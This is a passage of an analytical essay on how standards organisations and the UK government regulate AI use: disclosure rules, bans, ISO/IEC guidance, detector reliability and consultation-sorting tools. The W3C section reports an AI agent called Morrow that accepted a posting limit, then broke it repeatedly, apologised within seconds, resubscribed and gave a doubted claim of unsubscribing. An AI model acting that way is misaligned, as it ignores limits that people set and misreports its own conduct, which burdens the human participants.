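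Two of the warnings directly concern consensus. The board fears that automation will produce more text with less intention behind it, though it admits that W3C participants have always exchanged lengthy arguments. It calls the effect on readers "second-hand burdening", presumably by analogy with second-hand smoke. The second warning is about minutes, which W3C has long taken by hand. The board values this practice because it makes people step back and interpret how the room understood a discussion. Leaving minutes entirely to LLMs could lose this benefit and produce longer minutes with wrong or biased attributions.

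This is the best argument for human minutes, and it resembles Phillip Hallam-Baker's point that minutes should record a shared understanding. But it depends on the scribe having time to reflect, which the IETF's volunteers often don't have. W3C groups also don't always follow the tradition. In April, Dmitri Zagidulin said that the Credentials Community Group already used automatic scribing software, which single companies or individual volunteers had maintained at their own expense. The board objects only to "fully outsourcing" the work, so its position would allow a scribe to correct a generated draft.

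The board also suggests guardrails for people who use LLMs, on the principle that each person remains responsible for what they produce. CADE's news summary, *W3C advisory group outlines risks and uses of large language models*, describes the overall advice as using LLMs to assist, with people checking technical accuracy. It also lists help with summarising technical discussions among the benefits, although this isn't one of the three areas in the Note. Someone who read only CADE's summary could easily think the board had endorsed AI summaries of discussions, when its main comment on that subject is a warning about minutes.

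The Note has little formal force. The Advisory Board endorses it, but W3C and its members do not. Farrell and Feng thought it very relevant to their question and nearly as tentative as their draft.

### An AI agent joins the Credentials Community Group

W3C's Credentials Community Group works on digital credentials, such as diplomas or licences that let software verify who issued them. In February, Manu Sporny, one of its participants, wrote that some people privately wondered whether certain new members were bots. He said they weren't, since he had met some of them, but he found it hard to tell when an LLM's opinion had replaced the person's own.

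On April 3, another participant asked a newcomer called Morrow about itself. Morrow (2026) replied that it was an AI agent that ran continuously and took part "under my own name, not as a human proxy". It offered to comply with any participation policy, or to accept a decision that AI agents didn't belong on the list. Half an hour later, Sporny (2026) told it to post no more than once a week, on one topic and in two paragraphs, and the agent agreed within about two minutes.

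Morrow then posted twice more within hours, at seven paragraphs each time, as Steven Rowat (2026) pointed out. The agent apologized 79 seconds after Rowat's message. It attributed the breach to misreading the weekly limit as applying to each thread separately, and accepted a stricter version. Further posts followed. The next day Sporny asked the chairs to ban the bot, calling its analysis problematic and the volume of its posts spam that drowned out the human participants.

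On April 5 the agent introduced itself to the list again, saying it had subscribed the day before. Joe Andrieu asked who he needed to convince to have it removed. Mahmoud Alkhraishi, one of the chairs, answered that they were trying but had run into problems with the moderation tools. Andrieu (2026) then emailed the agent asking it to unsubscribe. It replied that it had, but he wondered whether that was true.

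Rowat and Sporny had dealt with Morrow as they would with a person, by explaining a rule and expecting that Morrow would follow it once it had acknowledged it. Apologizing usually embarrasses a human newcomer somewhat and makes them less likely to repeat the mistake. Morrow could produce an apology in just over a minute and post again. It had disclosed what it was, which let people decide how to respond but gave them no way to hold anyone to the agreement.

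Daniel Hardman (2026) thought the real problem was that the person behind the agent stayed hidden. He considered this unethical because people who write standards have a right to expect accountability from each other. He saw a known participant using an LLM for help as a different case. Liam Quin (2026) asked how a bot could sign the group's intellectual property agreements. Without a signature, whoever runs the bot might contribute an idea and later claim a patent on it. Quin suggested requiring the human behind any bot to be a participating member.

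On April 8 the chairs asked the group for a wider policy. Alkhraishi (2026) wrote that the list already had a rule against bots, which would stay, and that the group would follow W3C's rules on LLMs once they were fully implemented. He linked to the Advisory Board's statement, which only offers suggestions. In the meantime, he proposed three options and invited others:

1. Ban LLMs and agents from both the mailing list and work on specifications.
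2. Ban them from the list, but allow both in specification work if people disclose the use and a human reviews and approves the output.
3. Ban them from the list and ban autonomous agents everywhere, but allow LLMs in specification work with human review.

All three options would therefore ban LLMs from the mailing list. Alkhraishi explained that LLMs add noise and that a community shouldn't have to read what nobody took the time to write. He also noted that many members struggle with English and LLMs help them. Read literally, each option would stop someone like Feng from sending an email. The chairs may have meant to exclude only text that an LLM had composed, but the proposal didn't include that distinction.

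Members supported different options, often with amendments. Taylor Kendal preferred the second, while Amir Hameed Mir leaned towards the third with light disclosure added. Mir wanted to allow LLMs to help with language but keep them out of decisions on matters such as security and architecture. Melvin Carvalho, who was more enthusiastic about AI, argued that LLMs can draw on nearly all the web's specifications, whereas most people know only parts of them. He predicted that LLMs would beat humans on any quantitative test of standards work. He may well be right about technical knowledge, but that doesn't settle who should take part, because a consensus process also has to establish what the affected people will accept.

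Later that month Engvall started a second thread, "The Slopification of the CCG". The two threads together ran to more than 80 messages, according to W3C's index of the list for April 2026. Will Abramson (2026), who organises the group's weekly calls, wanted the list to be explicitly for humans, with clear steps leading to the removal of people who repeatedly posted material that took minutes to generate and hours to process. Steve Capell feared that most people would unsubscribe if nothing changed, but also that the group would become worthless if it were hostile to LLMs.

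It is unclear whether the chairs ever settled the matter. No message title in the April index mentions an adopted rule, nor does any thread title in W3C's *public-credentials@w3.org from July 2026 by thread* (2026) or the equivalent list for August. The chairs could have decided in a meeting or in a thread with an uninformative title, but a newcomer would have trouble finding the policy.

### ICANN's unwritten ban

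Matt Larson, ICANN's vice president of research, published a post about AI on March 24, 2026. According to Define Gravity's *Governance at Scale vs Truth at Scale*, he raised the problem of policy participation that people can generate in bulk. He also warned that summaries of authoritative ICANN data are a poor substitute for the exact primary material. His warning was about data, but the reasoning applies equally to records of objections.

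Two days later, Michael Palage, a long-time ICANN participant with hearing loss, wrote to its general counsel. Citing the Americans with Disabilities Act, he asked for an immediate waiver allowing any disabled community member to use an AI agent in ICANN's Zoom meetings (Palage, 2026, *Request for Reasonable Accommodations Under the ADA*). Staff had told him that ICANN prohibited such agents, and he asked for a copy of the policy. He accepted that Larson's concerns were legitimate but complained that the post gave no details of how AI could improve participation.

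ICANN's general counsel, John Jeffrey, replied on May 19 that ICANN does not currently authorise third-party AI agents in its Zoom sessions, including agents that join or act for a participant (ICANN, 2026). His reasons included the handling of personal data, doubts about accuracy and identity, accountability for what an agent contributes, and the need to preserve meaningful human participation in decisions. He added that ICANN already provides captions, transcripts, interpretation and recordings for public sessions, and has approved Zoom's own automatic transcription.

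Jeffrey also conceded that ICANN had no written policy to send. The ban was an administrative practice that meeting hosts had adopted after community members complained about unmanaged automated tools. ICANN hadn't documented it on its website, and neither the community nor the board had formally discussed it. This is an awkward way for an organisation that makes policy through open deliberation to restrict participation, even if the restriction itself is sensible.

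He tried to separate tools that support a person's own participation, to which ICANN doesn't object, from tools that independently attend, record, summarise or contribute. The distinction works in extreme cases. Captions on Palage's own screen clearly help him take part, while an agent that argues for him when he is elsewhere is contributing independently. But a deaf or hard-of-hearing participant may well want a tool that transcribes and summarises a fast discussion, which would fit both categories. One compromise would be to allow an agent that sends its notes only to the person who needs them and cannot speak or post. That would remove most of the doubt about who is contributing, though other participants might still object to being recorded.

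ICANN neither granted nor finally refused the waiver. Jeffrey asked whether Palage wanted a particular tool or any agent at all, whether the request covered only disabled people, and which functions the existing services failed to provide. These are reasonable questions, since Palage's letter didn't describe what an agent would do for him. But the existing services may be inadequate. *Agentic AI has ICANN in a pickle* (Murphy, 2026) calls Zoom's transcription "regularly incorrect and frequently hilarious", and someone who cannot hear the speaker has no easy way to spot its mistakes.

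Kevin Murphy, who reports on the domain name industry, believes that AI-generated responses have been filling ICANN's public comment periods for a couple of years. He suspects that some people submit them to qualify for travel funding. This is one observer's impression, but it suggests that keeping agents out of meetings deals with only part of the problem.

### Would disclosure help?

The most common proposal at the IETF and W3C was to require people to disclose their use of AI. Juan Casanova (2026) gave the best argument for it during the Credentials group's debate. Readers of human writing can safely assume that the writer has limited time and energy, some experience of the real world and an identity that is hard to discard. These assumptions no longer protect readers when an LLM lets even a well-meaning person produce large amounts of text that is almost right. Disclosure helps readers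 look for subtle errors where they are most likely. Without it, readers may have to treat every message with the same suspicion, and many will give up.

On this view, disclosure is useful even if the sender takes full responsibility for the message. Casanova would require it only when an LLM has supplied content, not for translation or grammar. Phillip Long made nearly the same distinction.

At the IETF, Bob Hinden favoured disclosing AI use in drafts, though probably not in emails. Brian Carpenter suggested using the submission form to ask authors whether they used AI to produce the draft and, if so, whether they personally verified the AI-generated material. For emails and reviews, he would ask people to add a line such as "AI contributed to this text." He thought a simple tick box would involve no harm or shame.

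Christian Huitema asked what counts as AI-generated. In his examples, one author refines a prompt many times until the result is acceptable, another writes a draft and has an LLM improve it, a third mixes the two methods paragraph by paragraph, and a fourth accepts or rejects a suggested ending for each sentence. Huitema thought the IETF should ask directly about the copyright and plagiarism problems it was worried about. Carpenter replied that he was asking only whether the authors had used AI, a yes-or-no question, and that the quality of the result could be judged through the normal process.

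This makes the question easy to answer, but also less informative. In the discussion that Farrell and Feng recorded, some participants feared that declarations would become like cookie banners, so common that nobody pays attention to them. If 90 out of 100 drafts carry the same label, a reader can learn almost nothing from it about which ones need extra care. Casanova's narrower rule would be more informative, but Huitema's examples are a problem for it. Carpenter's second question seems the most useful part of his proposal, because "yes, we verified it" is a specific claim that a reviewer can test by asking the authors about their text.

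Enforcement is the other difficulty. Levine expected the people with the worst AI-written drafts to lie, because they didn't understand the rules or because an employer paid a bonus for publishing an RFC. He wasn't against asking, but wanted the IETF to prepare for people who ignored the rule. Readers can't always catch them. Ma (2026), another Credentials group participant, reported a small experiment in which about 25% of people in the forum couldn't reliably distinguish LLM output from human writing. The others did better, but it is hard to know how much better without details of the test, and newer models will probably make the task harder. A wrong accusation would also be most likely to hurt someone whose English is merely unusual.

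Hardman wanted the Credentials group to address this with its own technology, by requiring credentials from both human and AI members. Kyle Den Hartog thought this unlikely to work, because nothing really prevents people from giving their agent the keys that prove their identity. A credential could therefore show who is answerable for a message without showing whether that person or their agent wrote it.

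A disclosure rule can still be useful when some people lie. The IETF already relies on participants to report relevant patents, a comparison Carpenter made himself. If a declaration turns out to be false, the group has something definite to act on. George Michaelson asked what would happen next, particularly if someone discovered the breach during the authors' final check before publication. Rejecting or delaying the document would require careful definitions and probably an appeals process. I think this is a stronger objection than that some people will cheat, because the IETF would have to write these rules even if cheating were rare.

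The bigger problem may be that disclosure hurts honest people. Feng described an AI-assisted workflow in detail, while Farrell regards ignoring such messages as rational. If many readers behave like Farrell, a careful non-native speaker who discloses will lose readers to a careless one who doesn't, and disclosure will discourage the people it was meant to protect. Disclosure needs a matching norm that readers won't dismiss a message just because it is labelled, and neither organisation has agreed on one. Nottingham asked whether publicly ignoring someone as a suspected LLM could itself count as harassment or unprofessional conduct.

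The IETF has some elements of a policy on AI use. The May 25 draft of *Guidelines for Ethics of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026) included guidelines for disclosing AI use, although the bodies that publish different series of RFCs could replace these with their own. *IETF Community Moderation* (Lear, 2026) set out new rules on disruptive participation, which allow moderators to address behaviour regardless of the tools used. But in July, Nottingham was still asking whether it is disruptive to point an LLM at a mailing list and have it argue autonomously.

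If a group regulates behaviour, it doesn't have to prove who wrote what. Adrian Gropper (2026) argued that it is unfair to restrict the tools of someone who takes full responsibility for a message, although he admitted that the group had no way to enforce that responsibility. Ma thought the real issue was verbosity and proposed caps on contributions, with one idea per message. A cap enforced by the software would have dealt with Morrow. It would also constrain a person with several good objections, so a group would need exceptions, perhaps for last calls.

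Other proposals would use AI to do the filtering. Capell proposed an automated moderator that would look for evidence of human analysis, and reported that in a trial on several messages it blocked the ones he would have blocked himself. The trial was tiny, and Capell was the only judge. In a message that Alan Karp quoted, Ma also suggested letting chairs or AI edit and summarise contributions "without loss of weight". Both methods could save a lot of reading, but either could remove a badly written objection that was correct. Senders would at least need a way to see what had happened to their messages and restore the originals.

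Engvall expected valuable discussion to move to places where taking part still takes effort, such as group calls. Some IETF participants likewise saw live meetings as a defence, because it is harder to hide behind an LLM in conversation. Moving discussion to live meetings would probably reduce slop. But non-native speakers and people with hearing loss have the most trouble with live discussion in fast English, and ICANN does not allow them to bring an AI agent to help.

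## What ISO, IEC and American standards developers allow and forbid

Unlike ICANN, ISO and IEC have written rules on AI. In 2026 they issued version 2.0 of their joint *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for IEC and ISO technical committees*, which applies to every officer and expert in their technical work. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, announced it on June 29 in *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026). The guidance permits considerable use of AI, but several American developers permit much less. One of them, ESTA, rejects comments and votes if it finds signs of AI-generated text in them.

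### One edit, three answers

IEC and ISO classify AI tools by who holds the licence. An individual tool is anything a participant obtains alone, such as a free chatbot, open-source software or a personal paid subscription. A national-member licensed tool comes from the participant's national standards organisation under a secure enterprise licence. An ISO/IEC licensed tool comes from the central offices in Geneva. Examples include Zoom for committee meetings and tools built into the Online Standards Development platform, where committees work on drafts. An annex sets out which uses are acceptable with each kind of tool:

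| Use | Individual tool | National-member tool | ISO/IEC tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, translating or transcribing committee meetings, including notes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brainstorming and research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting emails, within data protection and confidentiality rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refining, correcting, editing or formatting draft text | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Making or editing charts of research data in a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |
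| Translating a draft to aid understanding | No | Maybe | Yes |

"Maybe" means that the use may depend on the results of pilots and on later governance decisions.

Suppose a delegate wants to use AI to reword a clumsy sentence in the connector draft, which requires that the plug "shall" withstand being pulled out under load. The delegate can't use a personal chatbot subscription, may be able to use the national member's tool, and can use the one on the central platform. All three could run on the same LLM and return the same sentence. If the LLM changes "shall" to "should", it turns a requirement into a recommendation, whichever tool the delegate used. The American Petroleum Institute's *Procedures for Standards Development* (2025) gives this change as an example of a substantive one, which needs approval by ballot.

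National members must check that a tool they license complies with copyright law and handles confidential information securely, and that the supplier won't reuse what people enter or train models on it. Anyone using an individual tool bears all the risk and may not enter ISO or IEC content into it or use it to create such content. These precautions make sense for organisations that sell their standards and circulate unpublished drafts. But the checks on members' tools don't cover how often a tool misreports a meeting or changes the meaning of a clause.

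ISO's earlier guidance, version 1.1 of March 2025, was stricter. It counted a tool as licensed only if ISO's secretariat held the licence, and ISO didn't yet provide participants with any such tool, so they could use AI on ISO material for almost nothing except recording meetings. ISO also banned AI-generated text and images from its content without exception. In the annex, it listed individual products and tolerated ChatGPT and Perplexity for research, DeepL for translating non-ISO material and Grammarly for generic text. The new table should last longer, because a list of products dates quickly. Version 2.0 also lifts the ban on AI-generated text where a central office or national member supplies the tool.

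### "Do verify results or outputs"

Permitted use grew considerably between the two versions, but the instruction on checking barely changed. In 2025 ISO told people to "verify results or outputs", including any unexpected or inappropriate ones, from generative AI that its central office provided. In 2026 IEC and ISO extended the same sentence to tools from IEC and national members. Both versions add that verification may include feedback loops to refine the models, which seems to be a task for the tool's supplier.

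Neither version specifies a method, a sample size, an error limit or who should check. A secretary could skim AI-drafted minutes or compare every decision and objection with the recording, and either would count as verifying.

Checking a sample would count too, but it could easily miss an objection. Suppose a secretary has an LLM sort 300 comments on the connector, checks 30 at random and finds no mistakes. If the LLM misfiled one sustained objection, there was only a 10% chance that the sample included it. ISO has expertise in setting limits for such checks, since it publishes standards on how many items to inspect from a production batch and how many defects to accept.

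IEC and ISO describe their document as broad guidance that they will keep updating. A single checking procedure for every committee would be hard to write, because minutes of a routine meeting need less scrutiny than a record of disputed safety comments. Under the guidance, people should check sources, make sure tools work as intended, and tell their staff contacts what works and what doesn't. That feedback could eventually produce a good procedure, but for now each committee has to invent its own.

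The guidance lists transparency among its principles, which according to a footnote can include telling stakeholders how far a process was automated. But none of the instructions requires a secretary to tell the committee that AI drafted a document. Members who don't know this have no particular reason to look for the errors that LLMs tend to make.

The table also leaves out sorting comments, summarising ballots and proposing dispositions, the tasks through which AI could most easily affect how a committee handles objections. IEC and ISO call the table illustrative, so the omission neither permits nor forbids these tasks. A secretary can safely infer that comments on a draft may not be put into an individual tool, because they contain ISO or IEC material. Sorting them with a central tool is probably acceptable, since the same tool may edit the draft itself. However, every committee member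 can see an edited draft, whereas a wrong label might send a comment to the wrong subgroup without anyone else noticing.

The rules are less clear about using AI to propose dispositions. IEC and ISO forbid people to use AI as a substitute for attending, participating or "any other decision-making activity". A strict reading would forbid a secretary to propose replies with AI, while a more lenient one would allow it because the committee still decides. But a committee that considers 300 proposed replies in a seven-hour meeting has an average of 84 seconds for each, and will probably accept most of them.

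### Recording a meeting, and stopping the recording

Officers may use AI to record a meeting so they can write the minutes. They must tell everyone at the start and may go ahead only if nobody objects. Any participant can also have the recording switched off during an intervention. Ordinary delegates may not record, so private note-taking agents like those ICANN keeps out of its meetings would break these rules too.

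The right to stop the recording protects people who want to share something sensitive, but it can also cause AI-generated minutes to omit important points without a reviewer noticing. Suppose a delegate has the recording stopped before explaining that a competitor's unreleased connector caught fire in a test. Minutes generated from the transcript will leave out what may be the most serious objection of the day. The LLM will have summarized the transcript correctly, so a reviewer who compares the two will find no error. Somebody has to take notes by hand while the recording is stopped and add whatever the delegate is willing to have minuted, but the guidance includes no reminder to do so.

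The recording belongs to the secretary or committee manager, who must keep it from third parties. It can help settle a dispute about what happened, with a transcript if necessary. The guidance, which still cites the 2024 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, says the secretary should "preferably" destroy recordings and transcripts once the committee has approved the minutes. The 2026 Directives require this. People may speak more freely if they know the recording will be destroyed, but destroying it also limits any later audit.

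### Two American policies that restrict the tools

By contrast, the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes standards for oil and gas equipment and operations, forbids anyone to record its meetings, or use AI to transcribe or summarise "any meetings or discussions", without prior written approval from both the Standards Director and the general counsel's office. The lawyers' involvement suggests that legal exposure is a large part of the concern, since a transcript of competing companies discussing a standard could help someone bringing an antitrust case. API also wants its minutes kept to a concise statement of each issue, its resolution and any follow-up, so an AI summary that set out everyone's arguments would be too detailed.

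API's copying rules have a similar effect outside meetings. Participants may not copy or distribute drafts without staff authorisation, and each ballot draft carries a notice against reproducing or circulating it outside committee work without written approval. Pasting a ballot draft into a public chatbot without permission would seem to break both rules. ASTM International's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* explicitly prohibits entering ASTM standards into any AI tool.

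API protects written objections much better than spoken ones. The committee records each ballot comment as accepted, accepted in principle, noted or not accepted, and has to explain anything short of full acceptance. It must tell commenters the result in writing. If it finds the reasons for a negative vote unpersuasive, it has to send the objection to the other voters, who can then change their votes. If API ever approved AI for sorting comments, this procedure would catch many of the errors, because each commenter would see how the committee had handled their comment.

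The Institute of Inspection, Cleaning and Restoration Certification (IICRC) writes standards for jobs such as drying out flooded buildings. Its *AI Use Policy* forbids members of its consensus bodies, the groups that approve its standards, from using generative AI to write or revise drafts. They may use it to research a topic or summarise information, but if they draw on the results when writing, they must tell the rest of the group. They can't paste the results into a draft or write anything "substantially similar". Their prompts must be general and may not include IICRC's text or the title or number of a standard.

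Most of these rules protect IICRC's copyright, but they make the research somewhat worse. A member who wants to know whether newer evidence contradicts a drying requirement can't show the requirement to the AI tool. The rule that members must write the content themselves and take responsibility for it is more useful for accuracy. To put a claim in their own words, members usually need to understand it, and they may notice if it makes no sense.

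IICRC also prohibits reviewers from using AI at all. Under its policy, violators can lose their place on a consensus body or their access to IICRC's standards, but the policy doesn't provide for discarding an objection because AI helped write it.

### ESTA's complete ban

ESTA is a trade association for the entertainment technology industry, and its standards cover equipment such as stage rigging and lighting controls. On January 28, 2026, its Technical Standards Council approved a complete ban on AI use by anyone who sits on a voting body or comments on a public draft. They may not use AI to develop a draft, form any part of an opinion on one, or support a vote. ESTA (2026) justifies the ban by arguing that standards depend on human understanding, interpretation and judgement, which reliance on AI undermines.

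There are reasonable arguments for a complete ban. ESTA wants to know what its participants think, and the disputes at the IETF and W3C showed how much of experts' time AI-written messages can take up. A complete ban is also easier to state than a boundary between help with language and help with content. But ESTA defines AI as including any machine that performs activities normally thought to require human intelligence, which, read literally, includes translation software. A lighting engineer who wrote a comment in Spanish and translated it with DeepL would break the rule, even though every idea in it was the engineer's own.

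ESTA calls compliance "inherently trust-based". If it suspects AI use, it asks for disclosure and an explanation, and runs detection software on the text to look for "AI fingerprints", which it defines as patterns that positively identify text as AI-generated. It may also use human judgement to find them. If it finds them in a public comment, it irrevocably dismisses the comment as "non-responsive". If it finds them in an objection or a reason submitted with a ballot, it dismisses the vote. The participant can appeal under ESTA's general procedures.

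The policy doesn't specify a detector, a score threshold, a minimum length of text, or what would clear someone whose writing a detector had flagged.

The rule would affect opponents of a draft more than its supporters. A supporter can normally vote yes without writing anything, so a detector has nothing to examine. An opponent has to give reasons for the objection to have much effect. Suppose a ballot needs two-thirds in favour, as API's do, and receives 19 votes for and 11 against. The draft fails with 63%. If the organiser then dismisses two of the opponents' votes because of how they wrote their reasons, the draft passes 19 to 9, with 68%.

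### The duty to consider objections

ESTA, IICRC and API develop standards under ANSI's accreditation. ANSI requires developers to promptly consider the written views and objections of all participants. If an objection arrives during public comment or with a negative vote, and includes comments related to the proposal, the developer must try to resolve it and tell the objector in writing what it did and why. If the objector still disagrees, the developer must tell them that an appeals process exists.

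These duties come from ANSI's Essential Requirements. On February 13, about two weeks after ESTA approved its ban, ANSI (2026) reminded developers that the 2025 edition remained in effect unchanged. They had until March 9 to confirm that they fully complied, or they might jeopardize their accreditation.

ESTA's policy is hard to reconcile with ANSI's test, which is whether the comments relate to the proposal. An AI-written warning that a stage hoist's brake can slip under load plainly does. ESTA would dismiss it even if the participant had discovered the problem at work and used AI to describe it clearly. ESTA could reply that text written by AI doesn't express the participant's view, so there is nothing to consider. That would be wrong in this case, though it may be right about someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer without reading it.

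ESTA could also argue that asking for an explanation and allowing an appeal count as consideration. But its inquiry is about who wrote the text, so ESTA could rule against a participant who is right about the brake.

API's procedures impose the same duty, with narrow exceptions. API sets aside a negative vote only if it comes without comments or with unrelated ones. It may not dismiss an objection as merely procedural or philosophical, or because it suggests no alternative wording. Neither ANSI's requirement nor API's list of exceptions mentions how the objector produced the text.

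### Can detectors find AI text reliably?

Even if ANSI accepted ESTA's rule, the rule would be fair only if ESTA could reliably identify AI-generated text. Some evidence suggests that AI detectors are better than their poor reputation. In 2026 Epoch AI ran three commercial detectors on 495 passages by established writers, all published before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. With a sample of this size, the true false-positive rate of the first two could still be as high as about 0.6%, which is low. All three also caught almost everything that LLMs wrote from a simple prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% of passages in which an LLM imitated a particular author, and about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing.

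Those passages were about 500 words long. A ballot comment might read, "Change 'should' to 'shall' in 5.2, because the connector can spark when someone pulls it out under load." That is 18 words, or roughly 26 tokens (the words and word fragments that LLMs process).

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why text length matters so much in AI detection. Many detectors score each token by how typical it is of an LLM, then average the scores. An average over 10 tokens varies far more by chance than an average over 200, just as 10 coin tosses come out 70% heads more often than 200 do. If a detector uses the same cut-off for both lengths, it will wrongly flag short human texts much more often than long ones.

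If the average human score doesn't depend on length, the false-positive rate for a text of n tokens is 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀)). Here n₀ is the text length used to set the cut-off, z is the number of standard deviations from the human average to the cut-off at that length, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A 1% false-positive rate at n₀ tokens corresponds to a z of about 2.33. For texts a quarter as long, z√(n/n₀) is about 1.16, and the detector wrongly flags about 12% of human writing.

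Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two LLMs, behaved much like this in their tests. With a cut-off meant to flag 5% of 200-token human passages, it flagged 29% of those with 10 tokens and between 22% and 24% of those with 20 or 30. The connector comment would fall in the 20-to-30-token range. Two simpler detectors flagged very few short human texts, because their average score for human writing falls as texts get shorter, but they also lost most of their ability to detect AI text.

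Using a separate cut-off for each text length keeps the false-positive rate near 5%, but the detector then misses many AI passages. At 50 tokens, Binoculars caught 22% of them. Suppose ESTA received 200 comments of that length, 20 of which were AI-written. The detector would catch about four of those and wrongly flag nine of the other 180, so about two-thirds of the flagged comments would be human-written. Janga and Zhan propose that a detector should return no verdict when a text is too short for reliable detection, and that no decision about an individual should rest on a short-text detector alone.

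They didn't test commercial products, some of which may do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports near-zero error rates for Pangram, whereas open-source detection misclassified up to 78% of human text. According to The Decoder, Pangram's error rates in that study generally stayed below 1% even on short texts, while GPTZero and Originality.ai struggled with very short samples. The false-positive rate at ESTA could therefore be close to zero or above 50%, depending on which tool somebody there uses. ESTA could remove much of this uncertainty by naming a detector and testing it on comments from before 2022.

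Such a test would have to use standards comments, because results vary greatly with the kind of writing. At 50 tokens, one of Janga and Zhan's cut-offs wrongly flagged 13% of Wikipedia passages but less than 1% of news text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of earlier work, reports that literature reviews are prone to false positives, presumably because they are formal and formulaic. Many standards comments are even more formulaic than literature reviews.

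### Polished English and disguised text

The same review cites a 2023 study in which one detector flagged nearly 98% of English test essays by Chinese students. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to a professional editing service. On those from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as human-written, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Binoculars was one of the best, with a rate that rounds to zero. The manuscripts were mostly long, with a median of 950 words across the full collection, so a detector that does well on them could still do poorly on a one-sentence comment.

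Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a human editor. Editing raised the false-positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32%, and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Participants who ask a colleague to improve a comment's English could therefore be more or less likely to have it rejected as AI-generated, depending on the detector.

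AI editing is riskier. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an LLM rewrote those abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For rewritten abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. The LLM could change more than grammar, so lighter corrections might trigger fewer flags.

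ESTA would regard these flags as correct, because it bans all use of AI. But they don't show whether an LLM supplied the objection or only edited the wording. When Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written versions through software that disguises AI text, the two detectors caught at most 4%. A participant who uses AI to fix awkward English is thus much more likely to lose a comment than one who uses such software to deceive ESTA.

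ESTA would also have to decide which results count as finding a fingerprint. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text "Mixed", and GPTZero reports low, medium or high confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both detectors rarely applied the label "AI" to essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Counting mixed labels as well and accepting lower confidence raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold.

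### What an appeal could examine

A participant who appeals a plagiarism finding can look at the passage they supposedly copied, but an AI detector typically returns only a label and a score. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector can't provide evidence for its result, so nobody can check it. The participant would have to show that they had not used AI, perhaps with earlier drafts or a document's editing history, but few people keep drafts of an 18-word comment.

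An appeal can also be slow and expensive. API charges $500 to file one, though it can waive the fee in cases of hardship. It then allows 45 days to try to resolve the complaint, 45 to hold a hearing and 45 to issue a decision, more than four months in all. ESTA's timetable may be shorter. But ESTA dismisses comments and votes "irrevocably", so it is unclear what a successful appeal would restore, especially if the committee had already approved the standard.

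ESTA could keep its ban and avoid most of these problems by using a detector's result only as a reason to question the participant. Someone who had seen the hoist's brake slip could describe when it happened and under what load. ESTA would then consider the objection as ANSI requires, and could still penalise the participant for using AI, as IICRC does. If the participant couldn't explain the objection, the committee would have a good reason to find it unpersuasive. A disclosure rule instead of a ban would require the same conversation whenever somebody doubted a declaration. The conversation might take ten minutes per suspicious comment, and ANSI already expects the developer to write to every objector.

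## Sorting public consultation responses by AI in the United Kingdom

ISO and IEC tell people to verify AI output, but their guidance gives no figures on how often that output is wrong. The best published figures on sorting comments come from the UK government, which runs around 600 public consultations a year and sometimes receives more than 100,000 responses to a single one. Officials mostly want to know which concerns came up and how often, whereas a standards committee has to answer each comment. But the clerical work of sorting comments by theme is similar.

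The government's main tool for sorting consultation responses is Consult, built by the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a technical team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to the Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping*, Consult has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, and all central departments should get access from 2027. i.AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* stated in September 2026 that Consult was closed to new consultations while the team tested it on a few live ones. The Department for Transport has built and tested a separate tool. Its test was more informative because some of the people the tool was compared with could not see its answers.

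### How Consult works and where officials intervene

Officials have traditionally read a sample of the responses to each question, agreed on a list of themes, and trained a team to apply the list to every response. Consult automates this in two stages. Theme generation produces the list, and theme mapping applies it.

DSIT's *Consult*, the official record of the tool from May 2025, describes how it sorts responses. An LLM first adds background to the consultation question so that it makes sense on its own. It then labels each response as for or against the proposal, reads the responses in batches grouped by that label, and lists the topics in each batch. Further steps merge duplicates and reword the topics neutrally. In the mapping stage, the LLM decides which themes each response relates to and gives a reason for its choice. The record names OpenAI's GPT-4o as the LLM, so the 2025 results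 probably understate what a current LLM could do.

Officials can intervene after each stage. Once Consult has generated the themes, people who know the policy can add, merge, split, reword or remove them before signing off the list. After mapping, reviewers open the responses one at a time. The screen shows each response beside the list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked. The reviewer changes the ticks or leaves them, then saves the result. This makes checking quick, but reviewers see Consult's choices before they have settled on their own. DSIT says that Consult makes no decisions and so needs no appeals process.

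### Calculating an F1 score

Most of the evaluations measure agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) explains the score with an example response that could have any of four themes, A to D. The reviewer, whose answer counts as correct, assigns A and C, while Consult assigns only A.

Recall is the share of the correct themes that Consult found, which is one out of two, or 0.5. Precision is the share of Consult's themes that were correct, which is one out of one, or 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

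F1 = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision) = 2 / (1/0.5 + 1/1) = 2/3

An ordinary average would give 0.75. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number, so a tool can't earn a high score by assigning every theme or only the safest one. The evaluators calculate F1 for each response and then average the results. They leave out responses to which neither side assigned a theme, because F1 is undefined for them.

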